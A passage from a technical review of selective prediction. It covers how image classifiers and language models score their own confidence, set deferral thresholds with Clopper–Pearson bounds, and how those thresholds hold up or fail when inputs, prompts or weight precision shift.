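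The two results are compatible because they concern inputs that affect the signal inside the network differently. Multiplying an input by a large number makes the signal grow, while blurring a photograph usually makes it shrink. Kang and colleagues report two exceptions, and in both the signal grew. One was a set of adversarial digits, which an algorithm had altered to cause mistakes. The other came from a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Its predictions drifted towards the constant under blur but away from it under speckled noise, perhaps because the network responded to the rough texture as it would to wrinkles.

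An unfamiliar input can also share features with the training classes and so produce a strong signal. Hein and colleagues' digit classifier had an average confidence of 0.99 on digits, 0.82 on handwritten letters and 0.49 on greyscale photographs. Letters contain the strokes and loops that the network uses to recognize digits, and photographs mostly don't. Unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data are therefore riskier for deferral than very different ones.

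The drift towards a constant is also often too weak to protect a fixed threshold. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 91% of its test images, with an average confidence of 0.95. CIFAR-100 images show none of its ten classes, so every answer on them was wrong, but its average confidence fell only to 0.76, about a fifth of the way to the 0.1 of a uniform prediction. A threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images would have accepted 72% of the CIFAR-100 images and 78% of a set of photographed house numbers.

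Training can lower these scores. Hein and colleagues trained a second CIFAR-10 classifier to give uniform probabilities on noise images and on the worst cases close to them. Its average confidence on the house numbers fell from 0.80 to 0.26, with no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its confidence on CIFAR-100, whose images most resembled the training data, stayed at 0.76. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) changes the architecture to address the theorem directly, adding an extra class whose probability dominates as inputs move far from the data.

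### Choosing what the network falls back to

If predictions drift towards a constant, an engineer can try to choose a constant that leads to a cautious action. Kang and colleagues tested this with a network that predicts the reward for each possible action. A correct label earns 1, a wrong label earns −4, and abstaining earns 0. With ten classes, a network that ignored its input would predict 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining, so drifting towards these values makes the network abstain more often. The network did abstain more as the images became noisier, and it earned far more reward under shift than an ordinary classifier.

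The comparison favors the reward predictor because the ordinary classifier had no threshold, so it could never abstain. With these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability of being right is above 0.8. Kang and colleagues applied that rule to a classifier they had recalibrated on the shifted data, but only as an upper limit on performance. They did not test a plain threshold set on familiar data. They also say their method is probably no better than the best existing ones.

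A language model's fallback answer depends on its fine-tuning. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) define an unfamiliar example as one that the model could not answer before fine-tuning. Because the model has no relevant knowledge, it can reduce its training loss on such examples only by learning a good blind guess. Kang and colleagues propose that it then gives the same guess for any unfamiliar question.

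Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned on two versions of a multiple-choice dataset. In one, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A to D, and in the other, half were B and half were C. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread, and the second's approached half B and half C. In a trivia test, the answers to unfamiliar training questions were replaced with "I don't know", and the fine-tuned model gave that reply more often as questions became less familiar. Another model, trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels attached to random questions, gave the reply no more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones.

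The same thing happened to models that Kang and colleagues trained to judge whether an answer was right, whose outputs serve as confidence scores. Their scores on unfamiliar test examples moved towards 1 when every unfamiliar training example was a right answer, and towards 0 when every one was wrong. A trained score can therefore be high on an unfamiliar input only because of the labels on the few unfamiliar examples in its training set. An engineer building the training set can check those labels before training.

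### Output probability against an error predictor

Kamath and colleagues say they were the first to study selective prediction under a change of domain in language processing. They trained BERT, a very small model by current standards, on SQuAD. It correctly answered 81% of new SQuAD questions and between 18% and 48% of the questions in each of five other datasets. Deferring every unfamiliar question would have discarded many correct answers.

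Each test used 4,000 SQuAD questions and 4,000 from one of the other sets. Kamath and colleagues used a third set to represent unfamiliar questions that a developer might foresee. They trained an error predictor on 1,600 questions from this set and 1,600 from SQuAD, and trained another version on 3,200 SQuAD questions for comparison. The predictor was a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) with seven features: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. They averaged the results over all 20 ways of choosing the two non-SQuAD sets.

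| Score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Output probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Output probability, after training BERT on the foreseen questions too | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Error predictor trained on SQuAD | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Error predictor trained on SQuAD and the foreseen questions | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Average output probability over 30 runs with dropout | 57.5% | 29.6% |
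| Error predictor trained on both, with dropout features | 60.0% | 35.0% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The error predictor raised coverage by almost 8 points, less than a third of the gain a perfect ranking would have given. More than two thirds of the predictor's gain came without training on any unfamiliar questions, and adding the foreseen set to its training contributed the remaining 2.4 points. At 90% accuracy, the best method reached only about half the coverage of a perfect ranking.

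Output probability did badly because the same score corresponded to different accuracy on the two halves of the test. Among answers scored about 0.6, BERT was right on roughly 80% of the SQuAD questions and 45% of the unfamiliar ones. Scores were lower on average for unfamiliar questions, in line with the drift that Kang and colleagues describe, but not low enough to match the drop in accuracy. When the test contained only SQuAD questions or only unfamiliar ones, the error predictor had almost no advantage over output probability, so much of its value seems to come from making scores comparable across the two kinds of question. Removing passage length, which differs a lot between the sets, lowered the predictor's coverage at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 51.7%, which supports this reading. Removing all of the model's probabilities lowered it to 24.6%.

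Dropout switches off a random part of the network on each run. Averaging the output probability over 30 such runs did slightly better than the error predictor. It needed no labelled examples but took 30 times the computation. Another dropout score, based on how much the probability varied between runs, covered only 24.5% of questions at 80% accuracy, half as many as the output probability from a single run.

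The error predictor's performance also depended on the choice of foreseen questions. TriviaQA and SearchQA both take their passages from web pages, and each helped the error predictor most on the other. No set helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. When labelled questions from the new domain itself were available, training BERT on them and keeping output probability as the score worked better than using them to train an error predictor. The area under the risk–coverage curve (lower is better) was 16.35 with the first approach and 17.87 with the second.

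Kamath and colleagues read each coverage figure off the test questions' own risk–coverage curve. The figures therefore measure ranking quality, and reaching that coverage in practice would require already knowing the right threshold. The marking was also strict. Of 100 confident errors they examined on TriviaQA, 62 were acceptable answers or differed only slightly from the reference, so the true coverage was probably higher.

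Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, compared output probability with dropout, label smoothing (training on softened labels) and three kinds of error predictor. They used 17 datasets covering question answering, duplicate detection and sentence-pair inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). No method was consistently and considerably better than output probability. On sentence-pair inference, dropout improved the area under the risk–coverage curve by only 0.28 points on familiar data, and the gains on unfamiliar data were smaller. The error predictor in Kamath and colleagues' experiment improved the same measure by about 2 points. On adversarial datasets, which people had designed to exploit the models' weaknesses, most methods did worse than output probability. Dropout was more than 1.7 points worse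 on duplicate detection because the individual runs it averaged were inaccurate.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Varshney and colleagues trained their error predictors only on familiar data and scored each unfamiliar dataset separately. Kamath and colleagues also found that an error predictor helped little when they tested on a single kind of question. Real traffic is usually a mixture, so an engineer who expects inputs from a known new domain alongside the old one has reason to train an error predictor on both. Varshney and colleagues' results are a good reason to compare that predictor with output probability on every task. Their most elaborate predictor, a second BERT that read the whole input text, did worse than output probability in almost every test. They suspect this is because the questions a model gets right look much like the ones it gets wrong. Their simple predictors,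 which used the predicted label as a feature, gained most on an inference dataset where the model's accuracy varied by label, from 94% when it predicted "entailment" to 76% for "neutral".

### Training a model to predict its own success

A larger model offers a richer signal than seven features. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained models with up to 52 billion parameters to estimate, from the question alone, the chance that they would answer it correctly, a score called P(IK), for "I know". For each trivia question, the researchers sampled 30 answers from the model and used the share that were correct as the training target. They added one output to the model and fine-tuned the whole model to predict that share.

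They trained one version only on TriviaQA and another on four tasks, then tested both on those four tasks and on the GSM8K mathematics problems, which neither version was trained on. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the truth. Zero is perfect, and a constant confidence score of 0.5 would get at most 0.25.

| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
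|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA (guessing a passage's last word) | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

On arithmetic, the score learned from trivia kept its ranking quality but lost its calibration, so a new threshold could have fixed it. On LAMBADA it lost both. It gave low scores to nearly everything, and a cascade with the old threshold would have sent most queries to the large model. The scores were usually too low on tasks outside the training set. This fits the later finding about unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, because a model mostly gets the trivia questions it doesn't recognise wrong, so its default score for unfamiliar inputs should be low. After training on four tasks, the scores on GSM8K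 became too high instead. The Brier scores for GSM8K are misleadingly good, because the model gets most of those problems wrong and a low confidence score is therefore nearly always right.

Kadavath and colleagues also found that transfer improved as models grew and that the score responded to information in the prompt. On a question about an obscure rodeo museum, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia article. But much of the score seems to reflect how hard a question is for any model. They compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different data, using questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model's average score was only about 6 points higher on the questions it got right than on those the other got right.

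### Probes on newer models

More recent research mostly leaves the model unchanged and trains a small probe on its hidden states. The results conflict, and *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) shows that much of the conflict arises because studies differ in how far their test data is from their training data. The researchers trained over 2,000 probes, each on 1,800 examples, and tested each kind at five distances. Their measure compares the accuracy gained by rejecting low-scored answers with the gain from a perfect ranking. As with the deferral quality of image cascades, 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The table gives results on three sets of short-answer questions for the probe that transferred best, which reads a middle layer.

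| What the probe trained on | Probe, Llama 3.1 8B | Output probability, Llama 3.1 8B | Probe, Gemma 2 9B | Output probability, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training questions | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| A mix of other datasets, some from the same task | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| One other dataset from the same task | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Several datasets from a different task | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
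| One dataset from a different task | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.64 |

Output probability needs no training, so its column is constant. It beat the probe for every model in every row except the first, where it beat only Gemma's probe. Stacey and colleagues tested ten other methods built on trained probes, and only one beat output probability on unfamiliar short-answer questions, by 0.02 for Llama in the mildest setting. Of the earlier papers they surveyed, 46% had not compared their probes with a strong score that needs no training.

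The choice of which layer and tokens a probe reads made little difference on familiar questions but a large difference on unfamiliar ones. A probe on Llama's last layer scored 0.54 on familiar questions, not far below the middle layer's 0.63, but −0.14 after training on several datasets from a different task. Probes that run before the model answers also did worse than probes that read the answer. In a smaller comparison averaged over both models, a probe on the last token of the prompt scored 0.46 on familiar questions and 0.07 after training on a different task, while a probe that averaged over the answer's tokens scored 0.58 and 0.25. An engineer who probes the prompt to avoid generating a first answer would lose most of the score's value under a large shift.

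These results did not hold for long answers such as summaries. Output probability was at chance for Llama (−0.01) and slightly below chance for Gemma (−0.10), and probes fell from about 0.3 on familiar data to between −0.05 and 0.12 on other data. A summary can be worded in countless ways, so the probability of one exact wording carries little information about whether its content is right. Stacey and colleagues got somewhat better transfer on long answers when a language model marked them, so the automatic measure of correctness used for training may explain part of the failure. They did not test larger models because doing so needed too much computation.

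The hidden states still contain useful information after a shift, since a fresh probe that Stacey and colleagues trained on the new data worked well. This suggests that the direction marking right answers differs from one task to the next. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reaches the same conclusion, because the weights of probes trained separately on different tasks overlapped very little. Combinations of several probes did not transfer reliably either.

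Probes can also transfer well from one task to another but poorly in reverse, so testing one direction doesn't establish transfer in the other. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports results for probes trained on two tasks to predict a target related to error detection, which the paper calls verification. A probe trained on sentence-pair inference had an AUROC of 0.934 on trivia, close to the 0.986 of a probe trained on trivia itself. A probe trained on trivia had an AUROC of only 0.587 on inference, compared with 0.868 for a probe trained on inference.

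The choice of model seems to matter too. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measures how far probes on small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models beat a constant guess of the more common outcome. Llama's probes kept 81% of their margin on new datasets (15.2 points, down from 18.9). Gemma's probes had a larger margin than Qwen's on familiar data, but on new datasets both did worse on average than the constant guess. Much of Gemma's poor average comes from two sharp failures on PopQA, the set of questions about obscure things.

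Some of the remaining disagreement is explained by how much the datasets differ. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes transferred reasonably well to new datasets within a domain, especially in mathematics, but not consistently between domains, such as from factual questions to mathematics. A probe trained on last year's customer questions might therefore work on a new batch of them, but the evidence gives little reason to expect it to keep working if the service adds a coding assistant.

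### Agreement between repeated answers

If a model gives the same answer in nine of ten samples, a simple agreement score is 0.9. Unlike a probe, the score has no weights to fit, so it can't pick up patterns that hold only in the old domain. But it depends on the model varying its answers when it is unsure. A model that consistently gives the same wrong answer will get a perfect score, no matter how many samples are drawn.

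The best direct test of agreement under shift is *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026). The researchers calibrated an agreement-based score on mathematics problems in some languages and tested it on problems in other languages. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy among answers with similar scores, was 0.08 for their method and 0.14 for token probabilities. Their method also did best when they moved to other mathematics datasets or other question-answering datasets. These results are averages over several models.

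The method works in two stages. A version whose first stage used token probabilities did very well on familiar data but worse than the raw token probabilities on new mathematics datasets. The researchers attribute this to the relation between token probability and agreement changing from one dataset to another. A version with a learned first stage held up better. Both versions lose their statistical guarantee under shift.

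### Confidence that the model states in words

Users can ask a model how sure it is even when the provider reveals neither probabilities nor hidden states. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested commercially available models on a range of tasks and found them overconfident on average. The models were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave more finely graded confidence estimates.

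A model that is underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones can defer poorly under shift. Suppose its confidence is 80% on easy questions, where it is right 90% of the time, and 70% on hard questions, where it is right 40% of the time. A threshold of 0.65 accepts every answer. If the share of hard questions rises from 20% to 60%, selective risk rises from 20% to 40%, while average confidence falls only from 78% to 74%.

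Small models can be much worse calibrated. In *Confidence Before Answering* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model got 13.8% of mathematics problems right and had a calibration error of 0.77. If it was overconfident at every level, its average stated confidence was about 91%. In the same study, probes and separate assessor models improved calibration on familiar data, but not reliably on code and factual questions. The assessors' scores also clustered around 0.5, which makes it hard to separate answers with a threshold.

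A model's stated confidence can be wrong even when its hidden states contain a better estimate. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found one direction in a model's hidden states that tracked its accuracy and another that tracked its stated confidence. The two were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation. Reading the accuracy estimate from the hidden states and steering the stated confidence to match it gave a much lower calibration error than leaving the model alone. This method needs access to the hidden states, and it relies on a kind of learned direction that often fails to transfer between tasks.

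Another option is to train the model to state better-calibrated confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) describes models with 7 and 30 billion parameters that learned from mathematics problems to state a confidence both before and after reasoning. Their calibration also improved on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and on TriviaQA. The paper treats SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, as a more extreme shift and interprets it separately. Competing training methods were sometimes slightly better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but their calibration error was higher. If the engineer can label a few hundred examples from the new domain, ranking matters more, because the engineer can use those labels to correct the threshold. Without labels, the engineer has to keep the old threshold, so calibration matters more.

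Most measurements of transfer come from models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, so they are weak evidence about the largest current systems. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) is an attempt to test stated confidence in frontier models with 200 private multiple-choice questions. One of its four categories contains questions that nobody could answer, where a well-calibrated model should state a confidence no higher than the odds of guessing correctly.

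## Setting a threshold and moving it to a new domain

After choosing a confidence score, an engineer has to set the threshold. If the target is an error rate of at most 10% on accepted answers, the lowest threshold that meets it on the calibration set tends to be too low, because the calibration set is only a sample. For example, if a threshold has a true error rate of 12% and accepts 100 calibration answers, about one sample in three will contain 10 or fewer errors. The standard procedure allows for this sampling error by using an upper limit on the error rate instead of the observed rate.

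### The procedure step by step

The version below comes from Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*.

1. Choose α, the highest error rate to tolerate among accepted answers, and δ, the chance of exceeding it because of an unlucky calibration set. Salem and colleagues used 10% and 5%.
2. Run the system on the calibration set, and record each answer's score and whether the answer is right.
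3. List the candidate thresholds. Salem and colleagues used 100 evenly spaced quantiles of the calibration scores, so each candidate accepts about 1% more of the set than the one before.
4. For each candidate, count the accepted answers, n, and the errors among them, k. Then compute the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the true error rate.
5. Keep the lowest threshold whose bound is at most α. If none passes, defer everything.

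The Clopper–Pearson bound U is the true error rate at which a count of k errors or fewer would have a probability of exactly δ:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) · Uⁱ · (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ

If the true error rate were higher than U, a count this low would be even less likely. With no errors, the sum has a single term, (1 − U)ⁿ = δ, so

U = 1 − δ^(1/n)

For δ = 5%, 25 accepted answers without a single error give a bound of 11.3%, which fails a 10% limit. With 29 answers the bound is 9.8%, which passes. Each error raises the price:

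| Errors among accepted answers | Fewest accepted answers needed | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 0% |
| 1 | 46 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 61 | 3.3% |
| 10 | 167 | 6.0% |

With 500 accepted answers, the procedure allows up to 38 errors, or 7.6%. The allowed error rate moves closer to the limit as the calibration set grows, so a small set reduces coverage. Stricter limits need many more examples. Even with no errors, a 5% limit requires 59 accepted answers and a 1% limit requires 299. These counts include only accepted answers, so if the system accepts 30% of inputs at a given threshold, an engineer needs about 97 labelled examples to get 29 accepted answers.

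Wrong labels can make the threshold too strict or too loose. Salem and colleagues flipped a random share of the calibration labels for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Flipping 5% cut its coverage from 85% to 57%, and flipping 10% cut it to 9%. Most confident answers are right, so a random flip usually turns a right answer into an apparent error, and the procedure sets a stricter threshold. Labels from another AI model can instead make the threshold too loose.

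*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that flags sentences in AI-written medical summaries that the patient's record doesn't support. Bedi and colleagues wanted at most 15% of summaries to contain an unsupported sentence that the tool didn't flag. They then added artificial errors to the calibration labels. When those errors coincided with the scoring model's mistakes, the share rose to 16–17% on two datasets and 27% on a third. An engineer who uses one language model to label the answers of a closely related one takes the same risk.

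### What the guarantee covers

If later inputs are exchangeable with the calibration set, at least 95% of possible calibration sets should lead to a threshold with a true selective risk of 10% or less. An engineer with one calibration set can't know whether its threshold meets that limit. The 10% limit applies to the average over all accepted inputs, so the error rate can be much higher for a small group of them. The guarantee does not extend to coverage or to the quality of the fallback's answers.

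The procedure is also flawed because the Clopper–Pearson bound holds for one threshold fixed in advance, whereas step 5 tries 100 and picks the most permissive one that passes. Suppose ten of the candidates have true error rates slightly above 10%. Each has an almost 5% chance of passing by luck. If those chances were independent, at least one would pass about 40% of the time. The real probability is lower because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same answers, but it can still be above 5%.

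The simplest correction is to divide δ by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, each must then pass at 99.95% confidence, which raises the minimum number of accepted answers from 29 to 73, even if none of them are wrong. A correction that needs fewer accepted answers is to fix the order of the tests before looking at any labels. The engineer starts with a strict threshold, moves to more permissive ones, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can then approve an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. The first threshold must still accept at least 29 answers, or the sequence ends immediately.

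Bedi and colleagues needed an ordered search because their tool has two thresholds for missing facts, one for how important a sentence is and one for how likely the summary is to have left it out. They tested 441 pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, which required at least 19 documents at their limit of 15%. Dividing δ by 441 would have required 56. They also found that the two thresholds have to be calibrated together, because adding a second condition for sending something to a person can only reduce what the person sees. When they calibrated only the importance threshold and then added the other by hand, the tool missed an average of 19% to 50% of omissions, depending on the dataset.

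Salem and colleagues ran the procedure without correcting for the search. They tested three open models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, on ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 multiple-choice science questions from school tests. The confidence score was the probability a model gave to its chosen option. In each of 500 trials, they split the questions at random into calibration and test halves. Coverage averaged 85% for Qwen, 70% for Llama and 29% for Gemma. The error rate on accepted test answers exceeded 10% in 11% of trials for Qwen and in 9% for each of the other two, about twice the intended 5% of trials.

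Salem and colleagues attribute this to a small calibration set that makes the bound loose. But a loose upper bound is too high, which should make violations rarer. The search over 100 thresholds is a likelier cause, and so is the way they counted violations. The guarantee concerns the true error rate, but they compared the limit with the observed rate on about 500 accepted test answers, which varies by about a point from sampling alone. In a run at 97.5% confidence instead of 95%, Qwen's violation rate fell from 11% to 5.4%, and its coverage fell by only two points.

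### Changing the mix of easy and hard questions

Salem and colleagues tested a mixture shift by sorting the ARC questions into easy, medium and hard thirds. The calibration set had equal numbers of each, while the test set was half hard, a third medium and a sixth easy. They first defined difficulty by each model's own confidence score. Under that definition, a shift towards hard questions is automatically a shift towards low scores, which builds in some of the failure. They therefore repeated the test with difficulty defined by a different model's score.

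| Model | Trials over the limit, no shift | Trials over the limit, mixture shift | Mixture shift, difficulty from another model | Average risk, no shift | Average risk, mixture shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11% | 47% | 31% | 7.0% | 9.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9% | 32% | 36% | 6.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 15% | 39% | 5.4% | 5.1% |

The last column uses the models' own scores to define difficulty. Qwen's average risk rose by three points to almost exactly the 10% limit, and 47% of trials exceeded it. The threshold was meant to keep the error rate within the limit with 95% confidence but did so only about half the time, though the error rate was usually within a few points of 10%. Separate thresholds for each difficulty level removed the violations for Qwen and Llama.

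A more extreme test used only easy questions for calibration and only hard ones afterwards. When another model's score defined difficulty, Qwen's selective risk was 23.3%. The likely reason is that easy questions produce too few errors to keep the search from lowering the threshold. When Salem and colleagues both calibrated and tested on easy questions, the system accepted every answer with an error rate of 0.8%. If every candidate threshold passes, the procedure picks the lowest score in the calibration set, which depends on the range of scores among the easy questions, not on where errors become common. A threshold that accepts the whole calibration set is therefore suspect.

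In the opposite direction, a threshold set on hard questions gave zero coverage on easy ones. The models made too many errors on the hard questions for any candidate threshold to pass, so the procedure sent every question to the fallback. That is safe, but the system could have answered all the easy ones.

### Moving a threshold between datasets

The same pattern appears between whole benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, covers many academic subjects and is much harder than ARC for these models. Salem and colleagues chose a threshold on MMLU-Pro and used it on ARC. Llama's coverage was 28.8%, compared with 69.5% when the threshold was chosen on ARC. Qwen and Gemma answered no questions.

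In Salem and colleagues' own results, the procedure had no working threshold to transfer for Qwen and Gemma. Both models get more than 56% of MMLU-Pro questions wrong, and no threshold passed the 10% limit even on MMLU-Pro itself. Llama had a working threshold, but it accepted only 9% of MMLU-Pro questions. The lack of a threshold is a simpler explanation than the one Salem and colleagues suggest, which is that the scores of Qwen and Gemma shifted more between the two datasets than Llama's did.

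They also tried to move a threshold from Natural Questions, a set of real web searches, to TriviaQA. Coverage was zero, which they take as a sign that open-ended question sets are incompatible with each other. But coverage was also zero when they calibrated only on 500 labelled examples from TriviaQA, which can't be a failure of transfer. More likely, the models were not accurate enough on TriviaQA, or their scores did not rank answers well enough, for any threshold to keep errors at 10%.

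The results of both moves therefore reflect the 10% limit more than shifts in scores. Before attributing low coverage to a transferred threshold, an engineer should check what coverage a threshold set on the new domain would give.

### Changing the prompt or the precision

Salem and colleagues then kept the ARC questions and changed the prompt. In one version they asked the model to reason step by step, and in another they used formal academic wording. The table compares the threshold chosen with the default prompt to one chosen separately for each prompt.

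| Model and prompt | Risk, old threshold | Coverage, old threshold | Coverage, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, default | 7.3% | 86.9% | – |
| Qwen, reasoning | 20.3% | 67.4% | 36.0% |
| Qwen, formal | 7.8% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama, default | 7.7% | 72.9% | – |
| Llama, reasoning | 4.3% | 52.5% | 64.0% |
| Llama, formal | 9.9% | 81.2% | 76.0% |
| Gemma, default | 7.3% | 52.1% | – |
| Gemma, reasoning | 4.8% | 35.4% | 46.0% |
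| Gemma, formal | 6.2% | 50.4% | 59.9% |

Default coverage is higher here than in the main experiment, and much higher for Gemma, so comparisons between prompts are safer than comparisons between experiments. The new thresholds all gave a risk between 6.7% and 7.8%.

For Qwen, the reasoning prompt more than doubled the risk. Salem and colleagues explain that the prompt made the model more uncertain even when it was right, so the old threshold became too permissive. But a prompt that lowers confidence across the board makes a fixed threshold stricter, because only the most confident answers still clear it. Coverage should fall, as it did, but risk should also fall or stay about the same.

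Out of 1,000 questions, Qwen gave 869 accepted answers with the default prompt, of which about 63 were wrong. With the reasoning prompt, it gave 674, of which about 137 were wrong. Lower confidence can't explain the 74 additional errors among accepted answers. The threshold also had to go up, and coverage fell to 36%. If the scores had merely dropped, a lower threshold would have restored the old coverage.

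So either Qwen was wrong more often with the reasoning prompt, or its scores ranked right answers above wrong ones less reliably. Its accuracy under each prompt would help show which. One guess is that a score read from the probabilities of the answer options does not suit a model that would normally write out its reasoning first.

The explanation offered for Qwen fits the other two models better. For Llama and Gemma, both coverage and risk fell under the reasoning prompt, and lowering the threshold recovered part of the coverage. Salem and colleagues say that reasoning made these models more accurate and moved probability towards the right answers. If so, coverage at the same risk should have been higher than with the default prompt, but it fell from 73% to 64% for Llama and from 52% to 46% for Gemma.

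It is hard to guess which edits are harmless. The formal prompt made almost no difference to Qwen, but it raised Llama's risk from 7.7% to 9.9%, leaving almost no margin.

Storing a model's weights at lower precision also changes its scores. When Salem and colleagues went from 16-bit to 4-bit weights, each model lost about 3 points of accuracy. Coverage fell from 85% to 76% for Qwen, from 70% to 62% for Llama and from 29% to 6% for Gemma. Average risk stayed below 10% at every precision, but they chose a new threshold each time. The experiment therefore measures how much coverage falls after recalibration. It doesn't test whether the full-precision model's threshold would still work on the compressed model, and Salem and colleagues advise against reusing it.

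### Thresholds that survived a move

Other studies have moved thresholds to new domains with much better results. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) split long factual answers into single claims. If the model's stated confidence in a claim is below the threshold, their system replaces the claim with a vaguer version, or drops it if no version is safe enough. For example, "born on 24 July 1897" might become "born in the 1890s".

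Their threshold rule differs from the one above. For each calibration claim, they find the lowest threshold at which the system would output something correct. For a 10% target, they then choose a threshold high enough for 90% of the claims. The rule assumes that claims are exchangeable, which is doubtful because claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. The effective sample is therefore smaller than the number of claims.

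Goren and colleagues chose thresholds on LongFact, a set of open-ended questions on 38 subjects, and applied them to FactScore, which asks for biographies. The error rate stayed broadly in line with the target, especially when the target was low, although the results were less favourable than on LongFact. FactScore was the harder benchmark for four of the five models, so the move risked pushing errors above the target. However, the result is an average over the five models, so an error rate above the target in one model could be offset by one below it in another.

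Bedi and colleagues moved thresholds between five kinds of medical summary: doctor–patient conversations, hospital stays, radiology reports, discharge notes and research articles. They measured the average share of a document's omissions that the tool failed to show the clinician, with a limit of 15%. This differs from selective risk, but a missed omission is similar to a wrong answer that the system accepts. The share stayed within the limit in 19 of the 20 possible moves and was 15.5% in the other, from discharge notes to hospital stays.

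Bedi and colleagues credit this to the margin they started with. On its own dataset, each threshold missed between 2.1% and 10.3% of omissions. In 8 of the 20 moves, the transferred threshold missed more than the new dataset's own threshold would have, and the largest increase was 5.2 points. An increase of that size would stay within the limit from a starting miss rate of 5% but exceed it from 10%. To keep this margin, the clinician had to look at 62–72% of the source sentences on the three datasets with the longest documents. Bedi and colleagues still recommend recalibrating in a new domain.

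Their flags for unsupported sentences had less margin. When they calibrated on short discharge notes and tested on long ones, 17.5% of summaries contained an unflagged unsupported sentence, compared with 12.7% for a random split. This measure gets worse as summaries get longer because one missed sentence makes the whole summary a failure. If each sentence had an independent 1% chance of being a missed error, the failure rate would be 14% for 15 sentences and 26% for 30. The share of omissions missed doesn't rise with length in this way, and it stayed below 15% in every length test.

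A threshold can also fail when the inputs stay the same but a different person decides what counts as an error. Bedi and colleagues calibrated with labels from GPT-5, then asked two clinicians to label a sample. On the doctor–patient conversations, the tool missed 6.7% of the omissions one clinician marked and 21.0% of those the other marked. The sample had only 15 documents, so these figures are rough.

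Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, tested a shift that removed information by reducing the number of video frames. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. With up to 18 frames per video, a threshold on the model's stated confidence gave an error rate of about 9% at 63.7% coverage. With 6 frames, the same threshold kept the error rate at about 9%, but coverage fell to 53.7%.

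Ortiz treats this as a failure, because the median stated confidence was 0.9 in both cases even though the model saw a third as many frames. For deferral, it looks like a success, since the system answered fewer questions and kept the same error rate. The evidence for either reading is weak, because the system accepted only about 161 answers in the 6-frame test, so the true error rate could easily be 4 points higher or lower. A third of the questions also asked about things visible in a single frame, so the loss of frames may have mattered less than it seems.

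Chuang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Confident or Seek Stronger*, looked for a way to set a threshold without labels from the new domain. They tested cascades with eight small models, eight confidence scores and 14 datasets, and found that the distribution of scores depended more on the model and the type of score than on the dataset. They therefore built a general calibration set from existing benchmarks and report that it worked well for setting up deferral on new datasets.

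If the scores have the same distribution on a new dataset, the old threshold will defer about the same share of inputs, which helps an engineer limit calls to the large model. But the error rate can still change, because the same scores can correspond to different accuracy. For example, Chuang and colleagues found that a score obtained by asking Phi-3.5-mini whether its own answer is true ranked its answers well on arithmetic problems and poorly on common-sense questions.

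They also found that a probe trained on the other 13 datasets was consistently among the three best scores. Eight of the 14 datasets test common-sense reasoning and four test mathematics, so the probe had usually trained on datasets similar to the test set. This may explain why the result seems to contradict the poor transfer that Stacey and colleagues measured.

### Why some moves succeed

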